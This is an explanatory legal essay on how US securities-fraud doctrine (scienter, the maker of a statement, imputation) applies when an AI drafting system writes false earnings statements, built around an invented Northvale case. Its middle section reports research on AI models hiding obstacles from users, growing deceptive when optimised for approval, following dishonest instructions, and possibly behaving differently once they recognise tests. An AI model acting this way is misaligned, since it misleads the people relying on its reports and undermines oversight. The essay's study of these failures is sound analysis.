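# Assigning intent and liability when AI drafts misleading corporate statements

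## What a fraud claim requires, and the example used throughout

Publicly traded companies regularly publish statements for investors, such as annual and quarterly reports, earnings releases and scripts for analyst calls. Some companies now use AI models for part of this writing. Staff connect a model to the company's sales records, accounts and earlier filings, and instruct it to produce a draft. Here, the drafting system means the model together with the data, instructions and tools it uses to write. The approver is the person who reviews and corrects the draft and authorises its publication.

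Sometimes the draft contains a false sentence, and the approver believes it and lets it through. Investors buy shares at a price that the sentence helped keep up, and they lose money when the truth comes out. To sue for fraud, they have to show that somebody meant to deceive them, or came close to it. The approver did not. The model wrote the sentence, but nobody can sue a model. The company is a legal person, but it has no mind apart from the minds of the people who work for it. So there may be nobody with the state of mind that fraud requires.

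### The six elements of a Rule 10b-5 claim

The main US rule against this kind of falsehood is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule forbids schemes to defraud, untrue statements of material fact, omissions that make a statement misleading, and practices that operate as a fraud, all in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Neither the statute nor the rule expressly gives investors a right to sue. A federal court in Pennsylvania inferred one in 1946, on the old principle that where there is a right there is a remedy, and the Supreme Court accepted the inference in 1971 (Erickson, *Structural Scienter*, 2024).

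A private plaintiff must prove six things. Judge McKeown (2015), in *In re ChinaCast Education Corporation Securities Litigation*, lists them for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In plain words:

1. The defendant made a material misrepresentation or omission. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to think it important.
2. The defendant acted with scienter, the culpable state of mind that fraud requires.
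3. The misrepresentation had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The plaintiff relied on it.
5. The plaintiff lost money.
6. The misrepresentation caused the loss, as opposed to (say) a bad week for the whole market.

Reliance seems hard to prove, since few shareholders read earnings releases. Courts address this with a presumption called fraud on the market, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). It holds that a public falsehood distorts the share price, so anyone who trades at that price has in effect relied on the falsehood, unless the defendant can show otherwise. Erickson notes that, in practice, the plaintiff then has to show a public misrepresentation, scienter, and a fall in the price tied to the truth coming out. Using a drafting system changes little about the price fall, raises some questions about whose misrepresentation it is, and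 complicates scienter the most.

### Scienter and recklessness

The leading case on scienter is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), which concerned auditors who failed to detect a fraud. Leston Nay ran a small Chicago brokerage and owned 92% of its stock. From 1942 to 1966 he persuaded customers to put money into high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist. He also forbade anyone else to open mail addressed to him, even when he was away. The fraud came to light in 1968, when Nay killed himself and left a note. The customers sued Ernst & Ernst, which had audited the brokerage since 1946. They argued that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule, and that investigating the rule would have exposed the fraud. They expressly did not accuse the auditors of deliberate fraud, only of "inexcusable negligence".

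That concession lost them the case, because the Court held, by six votes to two, that a private claim for damages under Rule 10b-5 requires an allegation of scienter. Footnote 12 defined scienter as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Justice Powell's opinion rests mainly on the statute. Section 10(b) prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", and those words imply deliberate conduct. Where Congress wanted to impose liability for carelessness or innocent error, it had done so expressly in other sections. Investors can still bring claims under those sections without alleging intent. The wording of Rule 10b-5 could perhaps be read to cover innocent misstatements, but the SEC could not write a rule broader than the statute behind it.

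An auditor who should have found the mail rule is much like a finance chief who should have found the error in a draft before approving it. Both failed to check, and under *Hochfelder* that is not by itself fraud.

In footnote 12, the Court remarked that some areas of law treat recklessness as a form of intent, but it declined to decide whether reckless behaviour could ever be enough under Rule 10b-5, and it has not decided since. Lower courts soon accepted recklessness as enough. Most use a definition from *Franke v. Midwestern Oklahoma Development Authority*, a 1976 trial court decision in Oklahoma. The definition became influential largely because the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, adopted it a year later in *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (reproduced on Justia). It requires conduct that is "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care",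 which is well beyond even inexcusable negligence. The conduct must also create a danger of misleading investors that the defendant either knew about or that was "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it".

The second part is less clear than it looks about how much the defendant's own state of mind matters. The defendant in *Sundstrand*, a man named Meers, was a director of a company called SKI and also the broker for its proposed merger with Sundstrand, a deal that would have earned his firm $150,000. He knew of two reports that questioned SKI's accounting, which its board had discussed in at least 25 meetings, and he told Sundstrand about neither. Meers denied seeing any danger in this. The judges said an obvious danger was enough even if he had not appreciated it, and called recklessness of this kind the "functional equivalent of intent". But they also wrote that if Meers had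 genuinely forgotten the reports he would not be liable, however inexcusable the lapse. He lost because he was at a board meeting shortly before the deal where a fellow director asked whether Sundstrand knew of the reports and was told that it did not, so he could hardly have forgotten them.

One passage judges Meers by an outside standard, and the next by what was actually in his mind. Courts have not fully settled which to use. The Ninth Circuit's *Securities—Knowingly and Recklessly*, a model jury instruction revised in March 2026, keeps both branches of the formula, the known danger and the obvious one. But its commentary cites recent decisions in which the same court requires "deliberate recklessness" and counts it as scienter only to the extent that it reflects some intentional or conscious misconduct. That test is much more favorable than the instruction's formula to an approver who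 never opened the company's customer database.

*Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a short post on a California corporate law blog, starts from the same footnote and the same formula, and ends by suggesting that the question may become whether it is reckless to use AI to draft disclosure documents at all. This sensibly shifts attention from the model's supposed intentions to the choices of the people who used it. But the question is too broad to decide many cases, because the answer depends mostly on the details of the set-up. Using a drafting system with good data and a careful reviewer is hardly an extreme departure from ordinary care, but using one that has already produced false figures, with no reviewer, may well be.

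### From a person's mind to the company's

Investors usually want to recover from the company because it has the money. A company can act only through its people and, as McKeown writes in *ChinaCast*, can have scienter only through them. The securities statutes don't specify when an employee's acts and intentions become the company's, so courts borrow from agency law, the general law on people who act for others.

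Courts use two doctrines to hold a company liable for an employee's fraud. Respondeat superior ("let the master answer") makes an employer liable for what its employees do within the scope of their work. According to Erickson, English courts were applying it to shipowners and their crews by the late seventeenth century. Imputation treats one person's state of mind as the company's. If a sales director lies to investors on the company's behalf, respondeat superior makes the company liable for the lie, and imputation lets a court say that the company itself knew it was lying. The scope of an employee's work includes apparent authority, which is the authority outsiders reasonably believe the employee has, given the position the company put them in.

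*ChinaCast* shows how far imputation goes. Ron Chan, founder and chief executive of an education company listed on NASDAQ, moved $120 million of its money to accounts that he and his allies controlled, while assuring investors that nobody had raised concerns about the company's cash. When shareholders sued, the company invoked the adverse-interest exception, under which a court does not impute the state of mind of an agent who acts against the employer and purely for himself. The trial judge agreed, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the exception does not apply against innocent outsiders who relied on the agent's apparent authority, as shareholders do when they believe a chief executive's statements. The court reasoned that the company should bear the loss because it chose Chan and put him in a position of trust. *In re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation*, a comment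 in the *Harvard Law Review*, concluded that the decision effectively abolished the exception as a defence in fraud-on-the-market cases.

Imputation ordinarily attributes a person's state of mind to a company, which is generous to investors when that person had a guilty one. Courts disagree about whose states of mind count towards corporate scienter (the scienter of a company, however a plaintiff establishes it), and a few have been open to finding it even when no single employee had a guilty state of mind. But if a drafting system produced the false sentence and every employee believed it, there is no guilty state of mind to impute in the ordinary way.

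### The strong inference standard

A plaintiff must also survive the company's motion to dismiss, which decides the great majority of securities cases. On that motion, the judge decides whether the facts alleged in the complaint, if true, would make out a claim. Of the 6,550 securities class actions that Erickson counts since 1996, 5,980 had settled or been dismissed and only nine had gone to a verdict. A plaintiff who survives the motion will probably get a settlement.

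Congress made this stage unusually hard for plaintiffs in private securities suits. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires them to identify each misleading statement, explain why it is misleading, and state facts "giving rise to a strong inference" that the defendant had the required state of mind. They must do this before discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, because the Act pauses discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending.

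Congress did not define "strong inference", so the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd* (2007). Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks. Its shareholders alleged that the chief executive, Richard Notebaert, kept telling the market that demand was strong when he knew it was drying up. The shares, which had reached $67, fell to $15.87 after the company admitted the decline. The appeals court let the case proceed because a reasonable person *could* infer intent from the alleged facts. The Supreme Court found this test too lenient. A judge must accept the alleged facts as true, read them together, and weigh the guilty explanation against the innocent ones. The inference of scienter has to be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference" that the facts allow.

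Under this test, the plaintiff prevails when the inference of scienter is as strong as the innocent explanation. Justice Scalia objected that if a jade falcon disappeared from a room that only A and B could enter, nobody would call it a strong inference that B was the thief. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, thought the falcon's owner would find it strong enough. At trial, equally strong inferences are not enough, because the plaintiff must show that scienter is more likely than not.

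The Court also declined to require motive. Notebaert had apparently sold no shares while the price was high, but that did not bar the suit. A personal gain would still have helped the plaintiffs, and gaps and ambiguities in a complaint count against them. The Court said very little about the company itself, only that a jury would decide whether Notebaert "and, by imputation, Tellabs" had acted with scienter. It noted in a footnote that every appeals court to consider the question had accepted recklessness as sufficient for scienter, though the courts differed on the degree required.

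The comparison matters a good deal when a model wrote the statement, because the company can readily offer an innocent explanation (the model made a mistake and nobody noticed), and the plaintiff lacks access to the internal records that might contradict it.

### The Northvale example

In this invented case, Northvale, a listed US company, used a drafting system to write its quarterly earnings release. The published release included the statement that no customer accounting for more than 10% of revenue had given notice to end its contract. A customer worth 14% of revenue had given notice nine days earlier, and the notice was in a database that the drafting system had read. Northvale's finance chief reviewed the release for 20 minutes and approved it, believing it was entirely accurate. When the truth came out, the share price fell 18%, from $50 to $41. An investor who had bought 1,000 shares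 at $50, relying on the release, was $9,000 worse off.

If the sentence was false in law as well as in fact, and was Northvale's own statement, most of the six elements look easy to establish. Investors would care about the loss of a customer that size, as the fall in the share price suggests. They bought shares, their reliance can be presumed under the fraud-on-the-market theory, and their loss followed the disclosure. The remaining element, scienter, depends on facts that the release does not reveal. Only those facts differ among the four versions below.

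In version A, the notice had reached the database, but no human involved in the release had seen or heard of it.

In version B, an account manager knew because she had dealt with the customer and read the notice. She had no part in the release and did not see it before publication.

In version C, a sales vice president deliberately entered false data about the customer into the system, and the drafting system used it. The finance chief did not know this.

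In version D, the investor relations manager, who ran the drafting system for the release, told the model to make the quarter sound solid. The model returned a draft with a warning. He ignored the warning, and the draft went to the finance chief without it.

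## How false statements enter AI drafts and pass human review

When Northvale's share price falls, nobody outside the company can tell which of the four causes produced the false statement, and probably few people inside it can either. The source data may have been stale or wrong, or the model may have made something up, left out an inconvenient fact, or followed an instruction to paint a rosier picture. Somebody has to trace the false sentence back through the data, the instructions and the drafts, because a stale record leads to whoever keeps the database, while an instruction to be more positive leads to whoever typed it.

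### How much corporate text AI writes

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 537,413 corporate press releases from three distribution services, dated January 2022 to September 2024. It is hard to tell whether a model wrote any single short text, so they estimated the share of AI text across the whole collection. People and language models use some words at different rates. If P is the pattern of word use in human text, and Q the pattern in text that a model wrote or heavily reworked, then a mixed collection should look like (1 − α)P + αQ, where α is the share of AI text. The estimate is the α that fits best. For releases from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the share should be close to zero, the method gave 2–3%, so the false-positive error is small.

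The share then rose quickly. On Newswire it reached 24.3% in December 2023 and was still 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire, which is a better guide to listed companies because it leans towards larger corporations, it reached 16.4% and stayed there. On PRWeb it levelled off at around 15%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the plateau may be partly an illusion, since text from newer models is harder to tell from a person's.

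These figures are more than two years old and cover announcements of every kind, including earnings releases. They also combine two uses of AI that matter differently in a fraud case. An analyst who asks a model to tidy up a paragraph still supplies the facts, whereas Northvale's drafting system chose both the facts and the words. The share of corporate text produced the second way is presumably smaller than 24%, though it has probably grown as models have become better at working through a company's files.

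*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what UK companies disclose about AI, cites a 2025 warning by Chiu that generative AI may change who really writes the narrative parts of annual reports and how far readers can rely on them.

### Stale or wrong source data

A drafting system can read its sources correctly and still write something false because the sources are false. In version C, the sales vice president put bad data into the system. More often, presumably, nobody lies and a record is out of date.

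A model can get a fact wrong because it failed to find the right passage or because it misread it. *FinanceBench* (Islam et al., 2023) tested models on questions about company filings. When GPT-4 Turbo had to search a shared store of documents for the relevant passage, it got 81% of a 150-question sample wrong or declined to answer. When it was given the long filing directly, it answered 79% correctly. Most of its failures in the search test therefore came from not finding the right passage.

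Models have since become much better at finding information in long documents. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test in which eight similar requests are hidden in a very long synthetic conversation and the model must give the answer to a particular one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is several annual reports' worth of text. At up to a million tokens it scored 96.3%, against 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So a company that gives a current model all the relevant documents faces much less risk from misreading than it did in 2023, and more of the remaining risk comes from the documents themselves.

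Text carried over from old filings is one such risk. *The AI Risk Observatory* cites Dyer and colleagues (2017), who found that US annual reports were growing longer and more redundant. Companies were already reusing text from year to year before they used AI to draft it. Northvale's sentence about its large customers is the kind that can be repeated every quarter and remain after it becomes false. A drafting system that uses the last release as its template will tend to reproduce the sentence, and OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as its best model for keeping to existing templates. OpenAI also advertises the model for updating customer records. A company could therefore have one model updating the records that another model reads, without any person seeing the incorrect entry.

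### Invention

A language model writes by choosing likely next words, and a likely sentence can be false. Such a false statement is usually called a hallucination. Companies that train models publish hallucination rates, but these need careful interpretation.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on its internal hallucination benchmark, where lower is better, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to measure false claims that a model makes about its own abilities and tools. Such claims matter in drafting, since a model might claim to have checked a database that it cannot open, but the score is not a rate of false statements about a company's business. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and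 later back to 4.2%. Sol's changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to her that the technical documentation has barely any detail on the test and omits the number of items.

The improvement over the older model looks real because it appears in both sets of figures. But nobody can use the 4.2% figure to estimate how many false sentences an earnings release will contain.

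Even a much lower rate would matter, because a release contains many statements. Suppose, for illustration, that a release has 60 factual sentences and each has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If each sentence has a 0.1% chance of being false, it is still about 6%. Companies publish every quarter, so even a drafting system with a very low error rate will eventually produce a false sentence, and whether it is published will depend on whether the approver catches it.

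### Omission

An omission can mislead investors as much as a false figure, and it is harder to spot because there is no statement to check.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what its users want, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI also reports that instructions it added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the way a company sets up a model can affect how often they happen. The accompanying technical document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers them in a section on "blocker deception".

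These are general tests of how models report on their work, and none of them involves an earnings release, but they apply readily to Northvale. If the drafting system could not open the folder of customer notices and wrote the sentence anyway, the finance chief would see the same confident sentence as if the system had searched the folder and found nothing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, is more pessimistic than OpenAI about the similar scores on the other tests. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, partly because the models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are being tested. If he is right, a model may behave worse in a finance department than it did in testing.

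An omission can also be a side effect of the concise drafting customers want. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to pull only the context that matters into its documents instead of repeating unnecessary information. This usually makes documents better. But what matters in an earnings release is partly a legal question, so a model that cuts a draft down to what seems important has, in effect, made a first decision on materiality. The approver sees the resulting draft but usually not the material left out. OpenAI also says the model can fill routine gaps from context and ask questions when the answer could change the outcome. Whether it treats a missing customer record as a routine gap will depend on the case and its instructions.

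### Slanting under instructions or commercial pressure

In version D, the investor relations manager asked the model to make the quarter sound solid but did not ask for a false statement. Two lines of research suggest that this sort of request is riskier than it looks.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. In the sales simulation, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when they explicitly told the models to stay truthful and grounded. So telling a model in its prompt to be accurate doesn't reliably undo the effect of rewarding it for something else.

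Few companies would train a drafting system directly on the market's reaction to their releases, so this evidence bears only indirectly on earnings releases. But a team that keeps the prompts and phrasings analysts responded well to, and drops the rest, is doing the same thing slowly by hand. Liang and colleagues also point to a milder form of slanting, noting that generic AI wording may suit a company that wants to keep sensitive information from the public.

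*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) examines the people who give AI its instructions, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic set-up, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for a higher number. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for what it should report, but only 12–16% were when they had to set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

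This is probably because a vague goal lets people get a dishonest result without asking for one. Someone who would not type "report a six when I roll a two" will still turn a dial towards profit. In other studies in the series, participants gave instructions in ordinary language to either people or language models, and the models were far more likely than the people to carry out a fully dishonest instruction. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

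The stakes were small and the participants were anonymous, with no lawyers, auditors or careers to think about, so the percentages will not carry over to a finance department, though the difference between the conditions probably will. "Make the quarter sound solid" is a goal, not a rule, and the person who gives that instruction can sincerely say afterwards that he never told the model to hide anything.

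### Why reviewers miss the errors

Every route above ends with a person who could have caught the mistake. The approver at Northvale read the release for 20 minutes and believed all of it. That is less surprising than it may seem to an investor who has lost $9,000.

An analyst who writes that no customer above 10% of revenue has given notice has to check first, while an approver who reads the same sentence has to decide whether to check it. If the approver spends 20 minutes on a draft with 60 factual sentences, each gets 20 seconds. That may be long enough to compare a revenue figure with the accounts, but confirming the sentence about notice requires checking every customer of that size.

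People also rely on automated output more than they should, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants on business tasks, some with the help of GPT-4. One task was designed so that a spreadsheet seemed to give a complete answer, but details in the interview notes changed it. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Among those using AI, consultants who had received a short training in the tool did worse than those who had not. The consultants were skilled and familiar with this kind of work, and their own files contained the evidence that the model's answer was wrong.

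A 2026 model would probably get that task right, but this may not help the approver. Reviewers keep looking for errors when they find one in every draft, but they may stop after a year of finding none.

An AI draft gives reviewers few signs of which statements are false. A person's rough draft often shows where the writer was unsure, through a gap, a question mark or a note to confirm something with sales. In a model's draft, a sentence taken from the accounts and one the model made up are usually equally polished. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that the danger grows with the length of the good stretch before the error, because a reader who finds the first few paragraphs accurate becomes less careful just before reaching the fabrication.

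The paper supports this with a small mathematical model, which is weaker evidence than the paper makes it sound. It reduces a language model to a single attention step (the operation that weighs earlier words to choose the next one) and represents each kind of content by a few numbers, such as (0.8, 0) for correct law and (0.9, 0.5) for a legal falsehood. At each step, the calculation picks the content that best matches a weighted average of the text so far. Starting from some case facts and an unsettled legal question, it produces two restatements of the facts, then six pieces of correct law, then an invented case.

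Restrepo and colleagues attribute the switch to the unsettled question. By their numbers, however, the question weighs slightly against the falsehood, and the run of correct law causes it, because the numbers they chose for falsehood are larger than those for correct law and point in roughly the same direction. The switch therefore results from their choice of numbers and is weak evidence about when real models fabricate. Whatever causes the errors, the accuracy of a draft's opening is poor evidence about the rest.

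### Documented cases

The best-known example in a professional report is the consulting firm Deloitte's review of an Australian IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid about A$440,000 for the review and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a real law professor whose field he knew. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department posted a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte would repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

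A similar case emerged in Canada a month later. *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a health workforce plan Deloitte had prepared for the province cited research papers that do not exist. The plan cost about C$1.6 million. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

In both cases, a large firm with professional reviewers delivered work containing errors to a government, and outsiders found the errors after the work became public. They could do so because anyone can check whether a cited book exists. The same is true of the invented citations for which courts have sanctioned lawyers. Analysts and journalists cannot check Northvale's sentence because the customer list is confidential, so the error stays hidden until the customer leaves or the company corrects itself.

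This may partly explain why, as of early December 2026, no reported securities decision appears to have depended on a statement that an AI model drafted. Securities cases involving AI have mostly concerned what companies told investors about the technology. In March 2024, for example, the SEC reached settlements totaling $400,000 in penalties with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had exaggerated their use of AI. AI-drafted falsehoods may still have reached the market, since a published release does not normally show who or what wrote each sentence. Some companies may already have settled claims over sentences a model wrote without investors learning of its role.

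## Whose statement it is, and whether it is false

Rule 10b-5 forbids a person "to make" an untrue statement of material fact, and courts seldom treat a statement's drafter as its maker. This is an obstacle for an investor who learns that a model wrote Northvale's false sentence and wants to sue whoever is behind the drafting.

### The maker of a statement

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). Janus Capital Group created a family of mutual funds that its subsidiary managed. The funds were legally separate from both companies and had their own board of trustees. Their prospectuses suggested that the managers would curb market timing, a way of trading on delays in fund prices at the expense of other investors. In September 2003 New York's attorney general alleged that the managers had secretly allowed it. Investors withdrew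 money from the funds, which cut the subsidiary's fees, and the parent's shares fell from $17.68 to $13.50 within the month. The parent's shareholders sued both companies, arguing that the subsidiary had helped write the prospectuses.

By five votes to four, the Court held that the subsidiary had not made the statements. The maker of a statement is "the person or entity with ultimate authority over ...", including its content and whether and how to communicate it. Anyone without that control can only suggest what to say. Justice Thomas compared the drafter to a speechwriter, who may write every word of a speech while the speaker takes the credit or the blame. A name on a statement is ordinarily strong evidence that the named party alone made it.

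Under this definition, a drafting system is like a speechwriter because it cannot decide whether a release goes out. It is also not a legal person or entity. So Northvale's sentence has a maker even though no human composed it.

In *Janus*, the federal government asked the Court to read "make" as "create", which would have let investors sue someone who supplied false information for another person to publish. If the Court had agreed, courts would now have to decide who creates a sentence that a model wrote. The candidates would include whoever typed the instructions, whoever kept the data, and the company that trained the model. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general legal rules, including those on fraud, can deal with AI without new statutes, and *Janus* supports his argument at least on drafting.

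### Earnings releases, annual reports and chatbots

Northvale is the maker of its earnings release, because it issued the release under its own name and decided what went in. The finance chief is probably a maker too, because they made the final decision on both its content and its publication. That would be less clear if the chief executive or a committee had to sign off afterwards. The "ultimate authority" test is awkward inside a company, where nearly everyone has a superior. Justice Breyer objected in his dissent that corporate officials make statements every day that more senior people have the power to control.

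Attribution is easier for annual reports because people sign them. The SEC's form requires the signatures of the chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors, among others. A signature attributes the report to the signer, and most lower courts since *Janus* have treated executives who sign a filing as makers of its statements. A director who signs a model-drafted report after reading a third of it is therefore likely to be a maker of the statements in the rest as well. That alone does not establish fraud, which also requires scienter.

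Suppose Northvale puts a chatbot on its investor page. An investor asks whether any large customer is leaving, and the chatbot says no. Nobody at Northvale saw the answer before the investor did.

A court would probably treat Northvale as the maker of the chatbot's statement, although no reported securities decision seems to have settled the point. Northvale chose to install the chatbot, set its instructions, published its answers under the company's name and could switch it off at any time, and nobody else had more control. The company could argue that it had no authority over a sentence it never saw, but a company can have authority without using it. It might also cite a footnote in which the Supreme Court held that merely hosting a document on a website does not make it the host's own statement. The documents in that case were another entity's prospectuses, though, and a chatbot's answer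 has no other owner. Showing that any individual officer was also a maker would be much harder.

The fraud-on-the-market presumption will not help the investor who relied on the chatbot, because an answer to one person is not public and normally does not move the share price. This investor would have to prove direct reliance on the answer. A saved conversation makes that fairly easy for one person, but thousands of investors with different conversations could hardly sue together.

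### People who supply the falsehood or pass it on

The sales vice president in version C supplied the lie but is not its maker, because the Court rejected a definition of "maker" that would have covered this conduct.

Breyer thought this was the worst flaw in the majority's rule. He imagined guilty managers who write a false prospectus and fool both the board and the public. Under the rule, the managers did not make the false statements, because the innocent board had ultimate authority over the prospectus. He wrote that even the SEC might be unable to act, since it can pursue people who aid and abet a fraud only if somebody else committed it.

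Investors have more hope in Version C than in Breyer's example. The managers in his example worked for a separate company, but the vice president works for Northvale, the maker of the statement, so a court may be able to impute the vice president's intent to Northvale. The majority also left open liability under section 20(b) of the Exchange Act, which forbids a person to do through someone else what the person could not lawfully do directly. Deceiving a finance chief into approving a false release seems to be covered, but Breyer noted that there was very little authority on what the section means.

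The Court narrowed the gap eight years later in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo was a vice president at Charles Vista, a brokerage whose only client was a company with a device that could supposedly turn solid waste into gas. In 2009 he emailed potential investors a significant misstatement about the client's assets. Courthouse News reported that his boss had drafted the email. The SEC fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the industry for life.

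The appeals court in Washington held that Lorenzo was not the maker, since his boss had ultimate authority over the email. The Supreme Court upheld the sanctions anyway, by six votes to two, because the rule's bans on fraudulent schemes and practices cover a person who knowingly sends false statements to investors, even if that person is not the maker. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Lies and Schemes* (2019) explains that the decision matters most to private plaintiffs because, unlike the SEC, they could not already pursue people who assist a fraud.

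It is uncertain how far down the chain this liability extends. Breyer, this time writing for the majority, said that liability would typically be inappropriate for someone only tangentially involved, such as a mailroom clerk. Thomas, in dissent, agreed that a secretary should not be liable but found no principle in the majority's reasoning that would protect one. According to the Congressional Research Service, SEC enforcement lawyers read the decision as also covering deceptive conduct other than sending out the statement.

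That broader reading would help a case against the vice president in version C, who deceived colleagues but sent nothing to investors. The investor relations manager in version D is closer to Lorenzo if, as is common in that job, he sent the finished release to analysts himself. But Lorenzo did not contest that he had meant to deceive, and whether the manager's ignoring a warning comes close enough to intent depends on what the warning contained. The account manager in version B knew the truth but neither drafted nor sent the release, so *Lorenzo* does not apply to her.

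### The model's supplier

Private investors will find it very hard to hold the company that trained the model liable under Rule 10b-5, even though it has more money than the sales vice president and its product generated the false sentence.

In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 for aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else mislead investors. The investors in that case alleged that a bond issuer had overstated the value of the property backing its bonds, and that the bank responsible for checking the valuations had delayed its checks. Bills introduced in 2009 and 2010 would have let investors sue people who knowingly or recklessly assist a fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress has not enacted them.

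In *Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), a cable television company arranged sham transactions with its equipment suppliers, who signed backdated contracts, and used the deals to fool its auditor and inflate its reported revenue. The Court held that investors could not sue the suppliers, because the public never saw their deceptive acts and nothing they did made it "necessary or inevitable" for the company to record the deals as it did.

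A model supplier is further from the fraud than those companies were. It normally knows nothing about Northvale's customers and does not intend to deceive anyone about them. Northvale also decided what to publish. The "necessary or inevitable" argument is weaker for a chatbot, because no employee stands between the model's output and the investor, but Northvale still chose to let that output reach investors without review. The SEC can bring an action against anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a securities fraud, which might include a supplier that sold a tool it knew was inventing good news for earnings releases. An ordinary supplier of a general-purpose model faces little risk of such an action.

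Northvale might try to recover its own losses from the supplier under their contract, but suppliers' standard business terms tend to leave little room for this. They typically disclaim the accuracy of the output, make the customer responsible for checking it, and cap the supplier's liability at roughly a year's fees. Any indemnity they offer usually covers copyright claims, not false statements. If Northvale has 50 million shares, the $9 fall cut its market value by $450 million, and a refund of even $2 million in fees would be trivial by comparison.

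A large customer could negotiate for more, but federal courts have generally refused to enforce an indemnity for someone who knowingly committed securities fraud. An indemnity would therefore help Northvale least in the cases where its exposure under Rule 10b-5 is greatest. It could still cover the cost of defending a suit that fails, and perhaps claims that don't require proof of intent.

### Facts, and opinions that nobody formed

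Northvale's sentence about its large customers is a factual claim that anyone with access to the records could check. It is false in all four versions, whatever the finance chief believed. In the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Kagan gave the similar example of a chief executive who announces that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor had released a sharper television a month earlier, her statement would be false even if she did not know about the new product.

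If an executive says "I believe our televisions have the highest resolution," and she does believe it, her statement is true even if they don't. *Omnicare* concerned how far the words "I believe" protect a company. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing home residents. In its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it wrote that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued too. The funds did not need to show intent, because the law imposes strict liability for registration statements. (The Sixth Circuit's 2014 *Omnicare* decision on corporate scienter came from a different suit against the same company.)

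The Court held that an honest opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion is actionable if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false fact, as in "we believe our televisions are the sharpest because we use a patented technology" when there is no patent. It can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis, since investors expect a formal opinion to rest on meaningful inquiry and to fit "the information in the issuer's possession at the time". Appeals courts, including the Second and Ninth Circuits, have since applied this reasoning to Rule 10b-5. Lower courts have been inconsistent about opinions, according to an article in Law Journal Newsletters (2023), which proposes tighter limits on claims about omissions.

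Suppose Northvale's release also contained the sentence "we believe demand remains strong", which the model wrote because last quarter's release had a similar one.

The sentence states that Northvale holds a belief, so someone whose mind counts as Northvale's has to hold it. It is enough if the finance chief read the sentence, thought about it and agreed, since people often form beliefs from drafts they didn't write. If the finance chief skimmed past it, there may be no belief at all, and the sentence would be untrue about Northvale's state of mind even though nobody lied. The investor would still have to show that demand was weak, because the Supreme Court added that an opinion the speaker doesn't hold creates no liability if it happens to be right.

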